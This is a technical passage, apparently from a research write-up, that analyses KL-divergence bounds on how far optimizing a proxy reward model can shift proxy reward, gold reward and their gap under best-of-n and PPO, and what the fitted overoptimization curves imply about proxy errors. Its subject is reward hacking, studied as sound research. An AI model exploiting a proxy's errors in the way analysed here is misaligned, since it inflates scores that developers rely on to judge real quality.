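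### Bounded scores, and why σ is not the standard deviation

If a score cannot leave an interval of width w, we can get the square root without assuming anything else about its distribution. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(K/2). The average score can shift by at most w times the distance, so

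shift ≤ w√(K/2) = (w/2)√(2K)

This is the sub-Gaussian bound with σ = w/2. In the earlier flattery example, where flattering responses score 1 and the rest score 0, increasing flattery from 10% to 50% raises the average by 0.40, below the limit of 0.51. Increasing it to 100% raises the average by 0.90, but the limit of 1.07 is useless because the average cannot rise by more than 1. In general, the limit reaches the full width of the interval at K = 2 nats, so the range alone gives no useful limit beyond that point. Mroueh also considers boundedness an unrealistic assumption for reward models, since most end in a linear layer that can output any number.

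If we know the whole distribution, we can calculate ψ and find a smaller σ. For the flattery score, the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 0.427, compared with a standard deviation of 0.3. Increasing flattery from 10% to 90% takes 1.76 nats and raises the average by 0.80, which is exactly the ceiling for σ = 0.427. Using the standard deviation as σ would give 0.56, which is not a valid ceiling because the average of this two-valued score rises by more than that.

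The smallest σ is never below the standard deviation, because ψ(t) is approximately the variance times t²/2 when t is small. It equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution but can be much larger for a skewed one, such as an error that is usually zero and occasionally large. A measured gap above √2 × standard deviation × d therefore shows that the error isn't normal, but not that it has heavy tails.

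### When the tail is exponential

Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, extended Russo and Zou's result to any score with a finite ψ, because data in areas such as natural language processing often have longer tails than a normal distribution. One of their cases is the sub-gamma score, for which

ψ(t) ≤ σ²t² / (2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c

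The scale c describes how close the upper tail comes to an exponential one, and c = 0 gives back the sub-Gaussian condition. To minimize (K + ψ(t))/t, set t = √(2K)/(σ + c√(2K)). The K/t term is then σ√(K/2) + cK, and the ψ(t)/t term is σ√(K/2), so

shift ≤ σ√(2K) + cK

Mroueh gives the same limit for policies. Plotted against d, the limit is a straight line plus the parabola cd². The parabola exceeds the line once K passes 2σ²/c², which is 2 nats if c equals σ but 200 nats if c is a tenth of σ. A slightly exponential tail can therefore have no visible effect over the KL range of best-of-n and still matter in a long reinforcement-learning run.

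An exponential score with mean 1 has σ = 1 and c = 1. Its standard deviation is 1, like that of the standard normal score. The expected maximum of n such scores is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so the best-of-n gain over the mean is 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| n | Exponential score's gain | Sub-Gaussian line for σ = 1 | Sub-gamma ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 2.69 | 6.30 |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 3.44 | 9.35 |
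| 60,000 | 10.58 | 4.47 | 14.47 |

The gain is already above the sub-Gaussian line at n = 10, and at n = 60,000 it is more than twice as high as the line. It grows roughly linearly with K, so the curve bends upward when plotted against d.

If the reward has a heavy tail, ψ(t) is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality gives no bound. Best-of-n still has a finite bound for the sub-Weibull tails considered in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

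### Separate limits for proxy reward, gold reward and the gap

The bound applies separately to the proxy reward U, the gold reward V and the proxy error X. Each has its own σ, which depends on how that score varies among the reference policy's responses.

| Quantity | Parameter | Limit at distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in proxy reward | σ of U | At most σ√2 × d |
| Change in gold reward | σ of V | Between −σ√2 × d and +σ√2 × d |
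| Proxy-gold gap | σ of X | At most σ√2 × d |

One σ does not determine the others. The σ of the gap X is at most the sum of the σs of the proxy and gold rewards, but it is much smaller when the proxy follows the gold reward closely. If both rewards are normal with standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the σ of X is 0.45. At K = 8 nats, proxy reward can then rise by at most 4, gold reward must stay between −4 and 4, and the gap can be at most 1.79. The limit on the gap is the most useful of these if the proxy reward has been measured. With a proxy reward of 3, gold reward must be at least 1.21, whereas the limit on gold reward alone would allow −4. Mroueh also derives a limit on gold reward from the proxy's tails, with extra assumptions about how much the proxy overestimates.

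The gap is usually well below its ceiling because the optimizer selects for U rather than X. In the earlier example, gold reward is standard normal and the proxy adds independent normal noise of the same variance. The σ of X is 1, so the gap at n = 1,000 can be at most 3.44, but best-of-n produces only 2.29. Part of the shortfall arises because best-of-n isn't an exact tilt, which also keeps proxy reward at 94% of its ceiling. The rest arises because the correlation between U and X is only 0.71. Halving the proxy scores reduces both the correlation and the gap to zero, even though the σ of X is then 0.71 and the ceiling at n = 1,000 is 2.43.

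A small gap may mean only that high proxy scores and large errors rarely occur together in the responses the optimizer has reached.

### Why the bound cannot predict a peak

All of these limits are straight lines through the origin, and a straight line has no peak. Even if the proxy reward and the gap both followed straight lines, gold reward would also be a straight line, because it is the difference between them.

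With light tails, gold reward can keep rising without a peak. Gao and colleagues consider a normally distributed gold reward and a proxy that adds independent normal noise. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold reward rises with that score, with a slope equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of gold reward and noise. Stronger selection on the proxy therefore always increases average gold reward, although some of the apparent gain is noise. Since their measured gold curves do fall, they conclude that either the noise breaks these assumptions or something else causes the fall, such as the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data.

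Light tails also allow average gold reward to peak almost anywhere. Suppose that 89% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with proxy and gold scores of 0, and 10% are good, with both scores equal to 1. The remaining 1% exploit a flaw in the proxy and have a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of −1. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever it draws at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Average gold reward rises from 0.09 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 17, then falls to about zero at n = 69 and −0.27 at n = 100.

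The peak in gold reward moves if the share of exploits stays fixed while good responses replace ordinary ones, or the reverse. With 30% good responses, gold reward peaks at 0.79 when n = 8. With 1%, it never rises above its starting level. In all three cases the error is 3 for exploits and 0 for everything else, so its distribution, its σ and the ceiling on the gap are identical. The location of the peak depends on how quickly the optimizer runs out of genuine improvements, which can't be determined from the error distribution.

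### Why curves are straight near the origin

The earlier argument about small changes already explains why curves start as straight lines in d, without any ceiling. To find the slope, consider a small training step of size ε in a fixed direction, which multiplies the probability of each response y by 1 + εg(y), where g averages zero under the reference policy. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of K gives

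K ≈ ε² × (variance of g) / 2

because the terms proportional to ε cancel. The average score shifts by ε times the covariance between the score and g. Dividing by d removes ε:

shift / d ≈ √2 × (correlation between score and g) × (standard deviation of score)

This slope is finite whenever the score has finite variance, even if its tails are not sub-Gaussian. For example, the earlier power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, has no sub-Gaussian bound but has a standard deviation of 0.87. An optimizer moving in a fixed direction with bounded g would therefore produce a straight line with a slope of at most 1.22.

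The formula describes one direction at a time and does not limit every policy near the reference. In the earlier construction by Kwa and colleagues, the average error under this power law rises by at least about 1 at K = 0.013 nats, while a slope of 1.22 would give a rise of only 0.14. The small-change approximation fails there because the policy, though close to the reference in KL, multiplies the probability of some responses by a million.

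We should therefore expect a straight section at small d whether the tails are light or heavy. Only the curve's behaviour at larger d, where the small-change approximation no longer applies, can help distinguish them.

### Averaging over prompts

Experiments report averages over many prompts, each with its own distribution of scores. If prompt x has parameter σₓ and KL divergence Kₓ, its average score shifts by at most σₓ√(2Kₓ). Averaging over prompts and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

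average shift ≤ √(average of σₓ²) × √(2K)

where K is now the average KL divergence. Russo and Zou proved the corresponding result for estimates with unequal amounts of noise. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the bound with KL averaged over prompts to analyse a KL penalty. If developers subtract β for every nat, the penalized gain is at most σ√(2K) − βK, which never exceeds σ²/(2β) however far the policy moves.

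The relevant σ is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts don't count, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Suppose responses to easy prompts score around +3 and responses to hard prompts around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt. Pooling all the scores gives a standard deviation of 3.04. If scores are normal within each prompt, the correct ceiling at 2 nats is 1.0, but using the pooled standard deviation would give 6.1.

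Differences between prompts account for much of the score variance in real reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) estimated their share at 34% to 64% in six models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. For eighteen publicly released scorers on the original HelpSteer data, the share was 45% to 65%. If scores were normal within each prompt, using the pooled standard deviation would make the ceiling about 23% to 69% too high. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes the pooled spread but not the within-prompt spread or the best-of-n choice.

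Optimization methods also distribute KL differently across prompts. Best-of-n uses the same n everywhere, so Kₓ is nearly the same for every prompt with long, varied answers, and the ceiling depends on the plain average of σₓ. Tilting by the same t everywhere produces more KL on prompts with a wider spread, and for normal scores it reaches the higher ceiling from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If half the prompts have σₓ = 0.2 and the other half have σₓ = 1, the ceiling at an average KL of 2 nats is 1.20 with equal KL on every prompt and 1.44 with tilting.

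The distinction affects the scale of published gold curves. Gao and colleagues divided gold scores by their standard deviation but did not say whether they calculated it within prompts or across the pooled scores. If they pooled the scores and half the variance lay between prompts, the within-prompt standard deviation would be 0.71. A normally distributed gold score could then rise by at most 1.0 × d, rather than the 1.41 × d that a standard deviation of 1 would allow.

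## Comparing the fitted curves with the bound

We can test each curve in the experiments separately against the square-root limit. For gold reward, we can use algebra to find the distances at which the fitted formulas violate their limits. Proxy reward has no satisfactory formula, so we can compare only the shape of its curve with the limit.

### The shape of the proxy curve

The proxy curves that Gao and colleagues measured are slightly concave for best-of-n and nearly straight at high KL. Bai and colleagues saw no early bend in reinforcement learning, but they varied policy size along with reward model size. Plotted against √KL, a straight line or concave curve satisfies the bound everywhere if its initial slope is at most √2 times the σ of proxy reward.

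Best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy reward, so the shape of its proxy curve depends on how proxy scores are distributed among the reference policy's responses. The table shows the gain per unit of d for three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Uniform score | Normal score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.63 |
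| 100 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Uniform scores have a maximum, so their curve flattens, while exponential scores bend the curve upward. A slightly concave curve suggests an upper tail a little lighter than a normal distribution's. Part of the bend could come from the KL formula. Beirami and colleagues showed that it can overstate K. The overstatement tends to grow with n, which shifts the right-hand points too far right and makes a straight line look concave.

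Either way, the best-of-n data show no sign of an exponential upper tail in the proxy scores. This matters for choosing a method because, according to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), light-tailed rewards favour best-of-n and heavy-tailed ones call for more cautious selection. But a light-tailed proxy can still have a heavy-tailed error. If the proxy gives an ordinary score to a response with an extremely low gold score, the error is huge but isn't visible in the proxy scores.

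The curve's shape is less informative for reinforcement learning, because small changes to the policy give a nearly straight line in d for almost any score. Exponential tilting gives an exactly straight line when the score is normally distributed.

### Where the gold formulas break the limits

If gold reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, its average must stay between −1.414σd and +1.414σd. Dividing the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), by d turns this into a condition on the bracket:

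−1.414σ ≤ α − βd ≤ 1.414σ

The bracket is largest at the origin, so the formula respects the ceiling everywhere if α is at most 1.414σ. It falls through the floor once

d > (α + 1.414σ) / β

For reinforcement learning, the bracket is α − β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. The formula therefore breaks the ceiling near the origin and the floor at large distances:

ceiling broken when d < exp((α − 1.414σ)/β)

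floor broken when d > exp((α + 1.414σ)/β)

The next table uses illustrative coefficients and σ = 1. That value is right if gold scores are normally distributed for each prompt and Gao and colleagues divided them by the within-prompt standard deviation.

| | Best-of-n, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.6, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 7.1 nats | 16.4 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.07 | 1.01 |
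| Ceiling at the same distance | 3.77 | 5.73 |
| Formula breaks the ceiling | Never | Below 0.0015 nats |
| Formula breaks the floor | Above 218 nats | Above 10 million nats |

These conflicts are far outside the data. Best-of-n would need about 10⁹⁵ samples per prompt to reach 218 nats, where the formula predicts an average gold reward 21 standard deviations below the starting level. The reinforcement-learning floor is even farther from the data. If the optimized policy always chooses a token that the reference policy chooses with probability 1 in 50,000, that token adds 10.8 nats, so reaching 10 million nats would take more than 900,000 such tokens in a single response.

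PPO passes through the region near the origin in its first few updates. But at 0.0015 nats, the bound is only 0.054 standard deviations above the starting level, which is about the standard error of an average over 350 responses. Gao and colleagues also doubted their formula near the origin.

A smaller σ brings the conflicts closer but doesn't change the conclusion. With σ = 0.71, as in the earlier pooled-scaling example, the best-of-n formula falls below the floor at 144 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula exceeds the ceiling when KL is below 0.04 nats and falls below the floor when KL is above about 360,000 nats. A skewed gold distribution could have a larger σ, which would move all the conflicts further out.

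For best-of-n, the result hardly depends on the choice of coefficients. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and if α is within the ceiling, the curve meets the floor at no less than four times the peak's d, or sixteen times its K. A best-of-n curve could therefore fall below the floor within the measured 10 nats only if gold reward peaked below about 0.6 nats, which means at n = 3 or lower.

The best-of-n formula eventually falls below any sub-Gaussian floor because it equals αd − βK, and K grows faster than d. The sub-gamma limit from the previous section also has a term proportional to K. If the lower tail of gold reward is sub-gamma with a scale c of at least β, the formula stays within that limit at every distance. In the reinforcement-learning example, c = 0.00003 is enough to remove the conflict with the floor. Either formula can therefore be extended indefinitely only if gold reward has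 a heavier lower tail than a normal distribution, but the measured part of the curve gives no reason to extend it that far.

Comparing the gold reward with the bound is also a weak test. At 10 nats and σ = 1, the limits allow any average from −4.47 to +4.47 standard deviations. Only an extraordinarily good or bad proxy would violate them, so a result within the limits is weak evidence about the proxy's errors. The gap between proxy and gold reward is better evidence because its limit is narrower when the proxy is accurate.

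### Why reinforcement learning stays far below the ceiling

Gold reward is 28% of its upper bound at the best-of-n peak in the table and 18% at the reinforcement-learning peak. PPO uses more KL than best-of-n, so both optimization and overoptimization proceed more slowly as K increases.

Part of the explanation is that changes that affect no score still add to K, as in the earlier example of random punctuation. For any score, K splits exactly into two parts:

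K = K_score + K_rest

K_score is the KL divergence between the distributions of the score under the two policies. K_rest is the average divergence among responses that share the same score. Only K_score can move the average, so the limit tightens to

shift ≤ σ√(2 × K_score)

If a quarter of the total KL goes into K_score, the average score can reach at most half of its ordinary ceiling.

Suppose a policy learns to always choose one of two equally likely phrasings at 50 places in a long answer, with no effect on proxy or gold reward. Each choice adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of 35 nats. If changes that affect the score add another 5 nats, K is 40 nats and the square-root bound is 8.9σ, but the score can rise by at most 3.2σ.

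Best-of-n avoids this waste. The ratio of its probability for a response to the reference policy's depends only on how the response ranks by proxy reward, so K_rest is zero if no two responses share a score. It also leaves little room for improvement. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) measured this for a variant called best-of-Poisson, in which the number of samples is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. For uniformly distributed proxy scores, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than exponential tilting, which reaches any given average proxy reward with the least KL. Ordinary best-of-10 needs about 0.005 nats more than exponential tilting.

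Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a penalty, K grows roughly quadratically with the number of training steps. They also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They did not measure the split between K_score and K_rest, so it is unknown how much of PPO's extra KL comes from irrelevant changes. Some could instead come from reshaping the score distribution inefficiently.

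The inefficiency may not be specific to PPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The experimenters varied the KL penalty and plotted the reward model's score against K at the end of training. The two algorithms had very similar curves, and the differences seemed to be mostly noise. However, both used an explicit KL penalty, unlike most of the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues.

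Another proposed reason for falling short of the bound involves the tails of the score distribution under the optimized policy. Mroueh proves a family of bounds that combine those tails with the tails under the reference policy and can be tighter than the square-root bound. One of them uses the reverse KL divergence, from the reference policy to the optimized one. For best-of-n, this divergence is n − 1 − log n, which grows much faster than the forward divergence K. With a normal score and n = 10, the reverse bound is at least 2.15, which is looser than the square-root bound of 1.67.

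Best-of-n and PPO look more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. Gao and colleagues found that PPO initially has a larger proxy-gold gap at a given proxy reward, but later peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. The illustrative coefficients don't reproduce this difference in peak heights. Comparing the methods at equal K would make PPO seem much less prone to overoptimization, but much of that difference arises because PPO needs more KL to reach the same proxy reward.

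### What a KL penalty changes

The split of K also suggests that a KL penalty should move the proxy curve closer to its ceiling. A change that doesn't affect reward still increases the penalty, so training should favour changes that raise proxy reward.

The penalty test described earlier, in which the policy and the proxy both had 1.2 billion parameters, confirmed this for proxy reward. Since gold reward at a given K did not measurably improve at any penalty strength, all the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

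This is surprising because using KL more efficiently should normally also raise the gold reward somewhat. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of K, and Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect effect seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

The bound applies however the policy reached a given K, so the finding doesn't contradict it. But a penalty can bring the gap closer to the bound, so a proxy may look safer at a given K in an unpenalized run than it would be in a penalized one.

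### Does the bound explain the fall in gold reward?

The square-root limits are straight lines, so they cannot produce a peak by themselves. Mroueh adds assumptions about overestimation and concludes that the resulting inequality "explains the dip in performance" in the published gold curves.

The argument concerns exponential tilting, the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One policy tilts the reference policy by t times the proxy reward, and another by t times the gold reward, where t is the strength of the tilt. Their KL divergences are K_proxy and K_gold.

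For the proxy-tilted policy, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality when applied to t times proxy reward. Applied to t times gold reward, it gives only an upper limit. Subtracting the equality from the inequality gives

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − S

S = (1/t) × log(average of exp(tX) under the gold-tilted policy)

where X is the proxy error. S is large when the proxy overestimates responses, with extra weight on the most overestimated ones. Mroueh's Proposition 4 then assumes that S is at least δ × K_gold for some positive δ. Combining this with the square-root limit on proxy reward gives

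gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × K_proxy) − δ × K_gold

where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of proxy reward.

If the two KL divergences were equal, the right-hand side would have the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with a term in d that makes it rise and a subtracted term in d² that later makes it fall. But K_gold is the KL divergence of a policy optimized for gold reward, which these experiments do not train, and it need not grow with K_proxy. Suppose gold reward is 1 for 10% of the reference policy's responses and 0 for the rest. K_gold then cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The subtracted term, δ × K_gold, levels off while the square-root term keeps growing with K_proxy, so any fall in the upper limit is temporary.

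The assumption about S also contains most of what needs explaining, since it requires overestimation to grow in proportion to K_gold. Normal errors don't behave this way at large t. Take the earlier example of a standard normal gold reward and a proxy that adds independent normal noise of the same variance. The quantities are then

proxy gain = 2t, gold gain = t, S = t/2, K_gold = t²/2

S grows with t, but δ × K_gold grows with t², so the assumption holds only for t up to 1/δ. The upper limit in Proposition 4 becomes 2t − δt²/2, which peaks at t = 2/δ, twice the largest t for which the assumption holds, but the actual gold reward in the example keeps rising as t increases.

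Even if the upper bound eventually fell, gold reward would not have to peak where the bound does. A falling bound would force gold reward to decline only after the bound dropped below a level that gold reward had already reached. Proposition 4 shows that overestimation lowers the upper bound on gold reward, but it does not imply the measured peak.

Proposition 5, the version for best-of-n, contains no fall at all. It assumes that proxy and gold reward never differ by more than ε on any response. The average of their difference can then change by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies, so

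gold gain ≤ σ√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)) + 2ε × TV(n)

TV(n) = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

TV(n) is the largest possible total variation distance for best-of-n. It rises from 0.25 at n = 2 to 0.70 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. Both terms in the limit grow with n, and the proxy's error raises the limit.

The same proof shows that gold reward must rise by at least the proxy gain minus 2ε × TV(n). For a standard normal proxy score and ε = 0.5, that minimum rise is 0.84 at n = 10 and 2.25 at n = 1,000. Gold reward therefore cannot collapse while proxy reward keeps rising if errors are this small on every response.

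### Best-of-n with an imperfect proxy

Later theorems treat the proxy's errors more directly. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study soft best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. This method draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. They replace each score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

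Percentiles suit a method that depends only on rankings, but they remove information about the tails. A response that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points can have the same percentile as one it overrates by 5. On the percentile scale, every error lies between −1 and 1, so these results cannot show whether the original errors were heavy-tailed.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the workshop version, gives the full upper limit on the gold gain. The limit is a square-root term for the gain with a perfect proxy plus a term for the proxy's error, which is also added in Proposition 5. For ordinary best-of-n with any proxy error, the error term alone equals the full range of the scores, so the limit excludes no possible gain.

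A second result limits regret, the difference between the best achievable gold reward and the average gold reward of best-of-n. As n grows, the limit on regret falls towards

largest error × (√C_proxy + √C_gold)

C_proxy is one divided by the reference policy's probability of producing a response with the highest proxy reward, and C_gold is the same for gold reward. On a true-or-false question with equally likely answers, both are 2, so a largest error of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.28. For a long answer with probability 10⁻¹⁵, √C is about 30 million, so the limit is too large to be useful.

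For very large n, a direct argument gives a tighter limit on regret. Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest proxy reward. The proxy can overrate that response by at most the largest error, and underrate the best response by at most the same amount. Regret is therefore at most twice the largest error, or 0.2 in the true-or-false example. Neither limit implies a peak, and the one from Aminian and colleagues becomes more favourable as n increases.

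The workshop version defines overoptimization as any non-zero proxy error. In the 2026 version, Aminian and colleagues treat proxy error as a precondition for overoptimization, and use the term only when optimization is strong enough that the harm from error outweighs the improvement. The later definition fits the measured curves better, because gold reward rises at first even with a poor proxy.

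They also tested strong and weak reward models on responses from a 1-billion-parameter language model, while another language model judged true quality. With the weak reward model, quality declined at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate under mild conditions but still vulnerable to reward hacking.

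Khalaf and colleagues give an exact condition for the location of a peak. Let u be a response's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, and g(u) the average gold reward at that percentile. At a peak in n,

∫ g(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

At the peak, gold reward and log u are uncorrelated among the responses that best-of-n returns. Before the peak, those of these responses that the proxy ranks higher tend to have higher gold reward, and after it they tend to have lower gold reward. Where the peak falls depends on how gold reward changes along the proxy's ranking, which the square-root bound does not specify.

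Khalaf and colleagues also state that average gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, for any bounded gold reward. That is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for the bottom half of the proxy's ranking and for percentiles 99 to 99.9, and 0 elsewhere. Its average under best-of-n is

0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

This falls from 0.51 at n = 1 to 0.07 at n = 6, rises to 0.70 at n = 255 and drops below 0.01 at n = 5,000. The single turning point is guaranteed if g(u) changes direction at most once, for example when responses improve up to some proxy percentile and get worse beyond it. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made gold reward fall as proxy reward rose among the top-scoring responses, and kept the two scores identical for all the others. Average gold reward then rose and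 fell as n increased.

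## Inferring the error's tails from the proxy-gold gap

The square-root bound limits the proxy-gold gap under an assumption about the tails of the proxy error. Conversely, by the same inequality, a gap at a known KL divergence sets a minimum on how heavy the error's upper tail must be.

### Turning the bound round

For any score and any positive t, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives t × shift ≤ K + ψ(t). Take the proxy error X as the score, so that the shift is the proxy-gold gap G, and write K as d². Rearranging gives

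ψ(t) ≥ tG − d²

The left side depends only on the errors among the reference policy's responses, and the right side only on one measured point. The right side is a straight line in t with slope G and intercept −d², and ψ cannot fall below it. If the gap is 2.46 at 10 nats, ψ(5) must be at least 2.3 and ψ(8) at least 9.7. The line is negative for t below about 4, so it does not constrain ψ there, because ψ is never negative.

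A whole curve gives one such line for every point. At each t, the highest line is the best lower limit on ψ.

With enough policies, this procedure would recover ψ exactly. The reason is an identity that starts a proof in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018): ψ(t) is the largest value of t × shift − K over all distributions. The policy that reaches this maximum is the reference policy tilted by t times the error itself. Experimenters tilt or select by proxy reward instead, so their lines usually lie below ψ.

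For short answers, the best-of-n formula can give a K larger than the true KL. This only lowers the line, which weakens the conclusion about tails but cannot make it false.

### Implied sigma

If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then ψ(t) is at most σ²t²/2. This parabola must stay above the line from every measured point, so

σ² ≥ 2(tG − d²) / t²

for every positive t. The right side is largest at t = 2d²/G, where it equals G²/(2d²). Therefore

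σ ≥ G / (√2 × d)

The right-hand side is the implied sigma, the smallest sub-Gaussian parameter compatible with that point. A gap of 2.46 at 10 nats gives an implied sigma of 0.55.

The true parameter can be much larger than the gap implies. In the earlier example, where the gold reward is standard normal and the proxy adds independent noise of the same variance, σ is 1, but the gap at best-of-1,000 implies only 0.67.

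### The tail behind a best-of-n gap

The best-of-n formula for gold reward is d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues also fitted this formula to proxy reward, less successfully, and found a much smaller β. Subtracting the gold formula from the proxy formula gives a gap of the form

G = ad + bd²

where a is the difference between the two α values and b is the gold β minus the proxy β. Take the gold coefficients from the earlier example, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, and suppose that the proxy has α = 1.2 and β = 0.03. The gap is then 0.4d + 0.12d².

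Suppose for now that this form holds at every distance. The line from the point at distance d has height

t(ad + bd²) − d² = atd − (1 − bt)d²

For t below 1/b, the height is greatest at d = at/(2(1 − bt)). Substituting this distance gives

ψ(t) ≥ a²t² / (4(1 − bt))

This is the sub-gamma form, σ²t²/(2(1 − ct)), with variance factor σ² = a²/2 and scale c = b. The two match because the sub-gamma limit on the gap, σ√2 × d + cd², has the same shape as the assumed curve. With those parameters, the curve would equal the limit at every d.

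For t at or above 1/b, the height grows without limit as d increases, so ψ(t) is infinite. The lightest tail that the formula allows is therefore roughly that of an exponential distribution with mean b. With b = 0.12, for example, the formula makes ψ(t) infinite for t at or above 8.3. If the chance of an error above x shrank at least as fast as e^(−9x), ψ(t) would be finite for every t below 9, which contradicts the formula.

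The next table compares this lower limit with the one from data that stop at 10 nats. The last column gives ψ for a normal error with standard deviation 0.9.

| t | Lower limit, formula at every d | Lower limit, data up to 10 nats | ψ of a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.7 | 25.9 |
| 9 | Infinite | 12.2 | 32.8 |

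The formula rules out this normal error, but the data do not. At t = 8, the limit of 64 comes from the point at d = 40, a KL divergence of 1,600 nats, which no best-of-n experiment will ever reach.

Even if we accept the extrapolation, an exponential tail with mean 0.12 is very thin at ordinary error sizes. An error with that distribution exceeds 2 about once in 17 million responses, while a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.9 exceeds 2 about once in 76. The exponential tail becomes heavier only for errors above about 13, which both distributions produce about once in 10⁴⁷ responses. "At least as heavy as an exponential" describes the far end of the tail, so it can be true of a proxy that rarely makes large mistakes.

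Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients without reference to tails. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and the gold α to "regressional Goodhart", in which selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise. They expect most of the β term to come from "extremal Goodhart", in which optimization reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. This explanation is compatible with the one based on tails, because the reference policy also occasionally produces such responses, and if the proxy overrates them, they form the upper tail of the error. Since the gold β fell as proxies grew, b would probably fall too, and halving b halves the mean of the exponential tail.

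### Why reinforcement learning points to a lighter tail

The reinforcement-learning formula for gold reward, d(α − β log d), leads to a different conclusion. If proxy reward is a straight line in d, the gap is

G = d(a + β log d)

where a is the proxy's slope minus the gold α. With the earlier α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 and a proxy slope of 0.8, the gap is d(0.2 + 0.25 log d). Close to the origin this is negative, because the gold formula is too steep there, so we should use it only at larger distances.

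The implied σ is 0.34 at 10 nats, 0.55 at 100 nats and 0.75 at 1,000 nats. Each tenfold increase in K adds about 0.20, so no fixed σ is large enough for every K, but the growth is very slow.

To find the limit on ψ, set the derivative of tG − d² to zero. The best distance satisfies 2d = t(a + β + β log d), and the height of the line at that distance is d² − βtd. For large t, the distance is roughly (β/2) × t log t, so

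ψ(t) is at least roughly (β²/4) × t² × (log t)²

A normal error has ψ proportional to t². The extra factor of (log t)² means a slightly heavier tail, and we can estimate its shape. A policy that returns only responses with an error above x has a K of minus the logarithm of their original probability, and its gap is above x. If the largest possible gap at K nats is about x, the chance of an error above x is therefore about e^(−K). A gap of βd log d reaches x at a K of about x²/(β log x)², which gives a tail of about

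exp(−x² / (β log x)²)

compared with exp(−x²/(2σ²)) for a normal error.

The best-of-n and reinforcement learning results are consistent because each gives only a lower limit on how heavy the error's tail is. Best-of-n implies a tail at least as heavy as an exponential one, while reinforcement learning implies one at least slightly heavier than normal. Both methods start from the same reference policy and use the same two scores, so there is only one ψ. It has to lie above all the lines from both experiments, so the stronger limit applies at each t.

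The sub-gamma tail from the best-of-n formula allows a gap of up to 16 at 100 nats. The reinforcement-learning gap at that distance is 7.8, but this doesn't show that the limit is lower, since an optimizer need not reach it.

If both formulas held at every distance, best-of-n would give the stronger limit, since it makes ψ infinite for t above 8.3. But real data cover only a limited range of distances. If the best-of-n data stop at 10 nats and the reinforcement-learning data at 100, best-of-n gives the higher limit for t up to about 16, and reinforcement learning does above that. Large t corresponds to large, rare errors, which best-of-n cannot reach with a practical number of samples.

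The earlier split of K can strengthen the reinforcement-learning limit, because the limit still holds if K counts only the divergence between the error's distributions under the optimized and reference policies. If that divergence is 5 nats out of a total of 40, a gap of 2 implies a sigma of at least 0.63 rather than 0.22. Experimenters could estimate the smaller divergence from the scores they already have, but accurate estimates are hard when the optimized policy produces errors that are very rare under the reference policy.

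### The exponent rule for sub-Weibull tails

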